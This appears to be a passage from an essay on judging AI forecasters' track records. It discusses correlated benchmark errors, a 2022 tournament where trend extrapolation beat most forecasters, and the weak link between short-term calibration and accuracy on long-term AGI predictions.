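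More benchmark questions from the same years would add little evidence, because their forecast errors are correlated. If the correlation between errors were 0.5, the five AI Digest benchmarks would provide less evidence than two independent questions. The combined record since 2022 may be equivalent to only a handful of independent tests.

An algorithm's rule is explicit, unlike a person's judgment, so a researcher can apply it to many past dates. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend. The median of all their forecasts was considerably more accurate but still did not beat it. However, most of the 38 resolved questions were not about AI, and many concerned slow-moving quantities that suit extrapolation. For AI forecasting, the better lesson is that forecasters gave too little probability to rapid change on the four AI outcomes.

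Forecasters who do well on short-term questions may not do well on long-term ones. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone can be well calibrated on next year's benchmark score but badly calibrated on when AGI will arrive. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk. In the one-year AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected such machines later. Both groups could see the same trends, and the one-year results did not test their disagreement about what comes after 2030.
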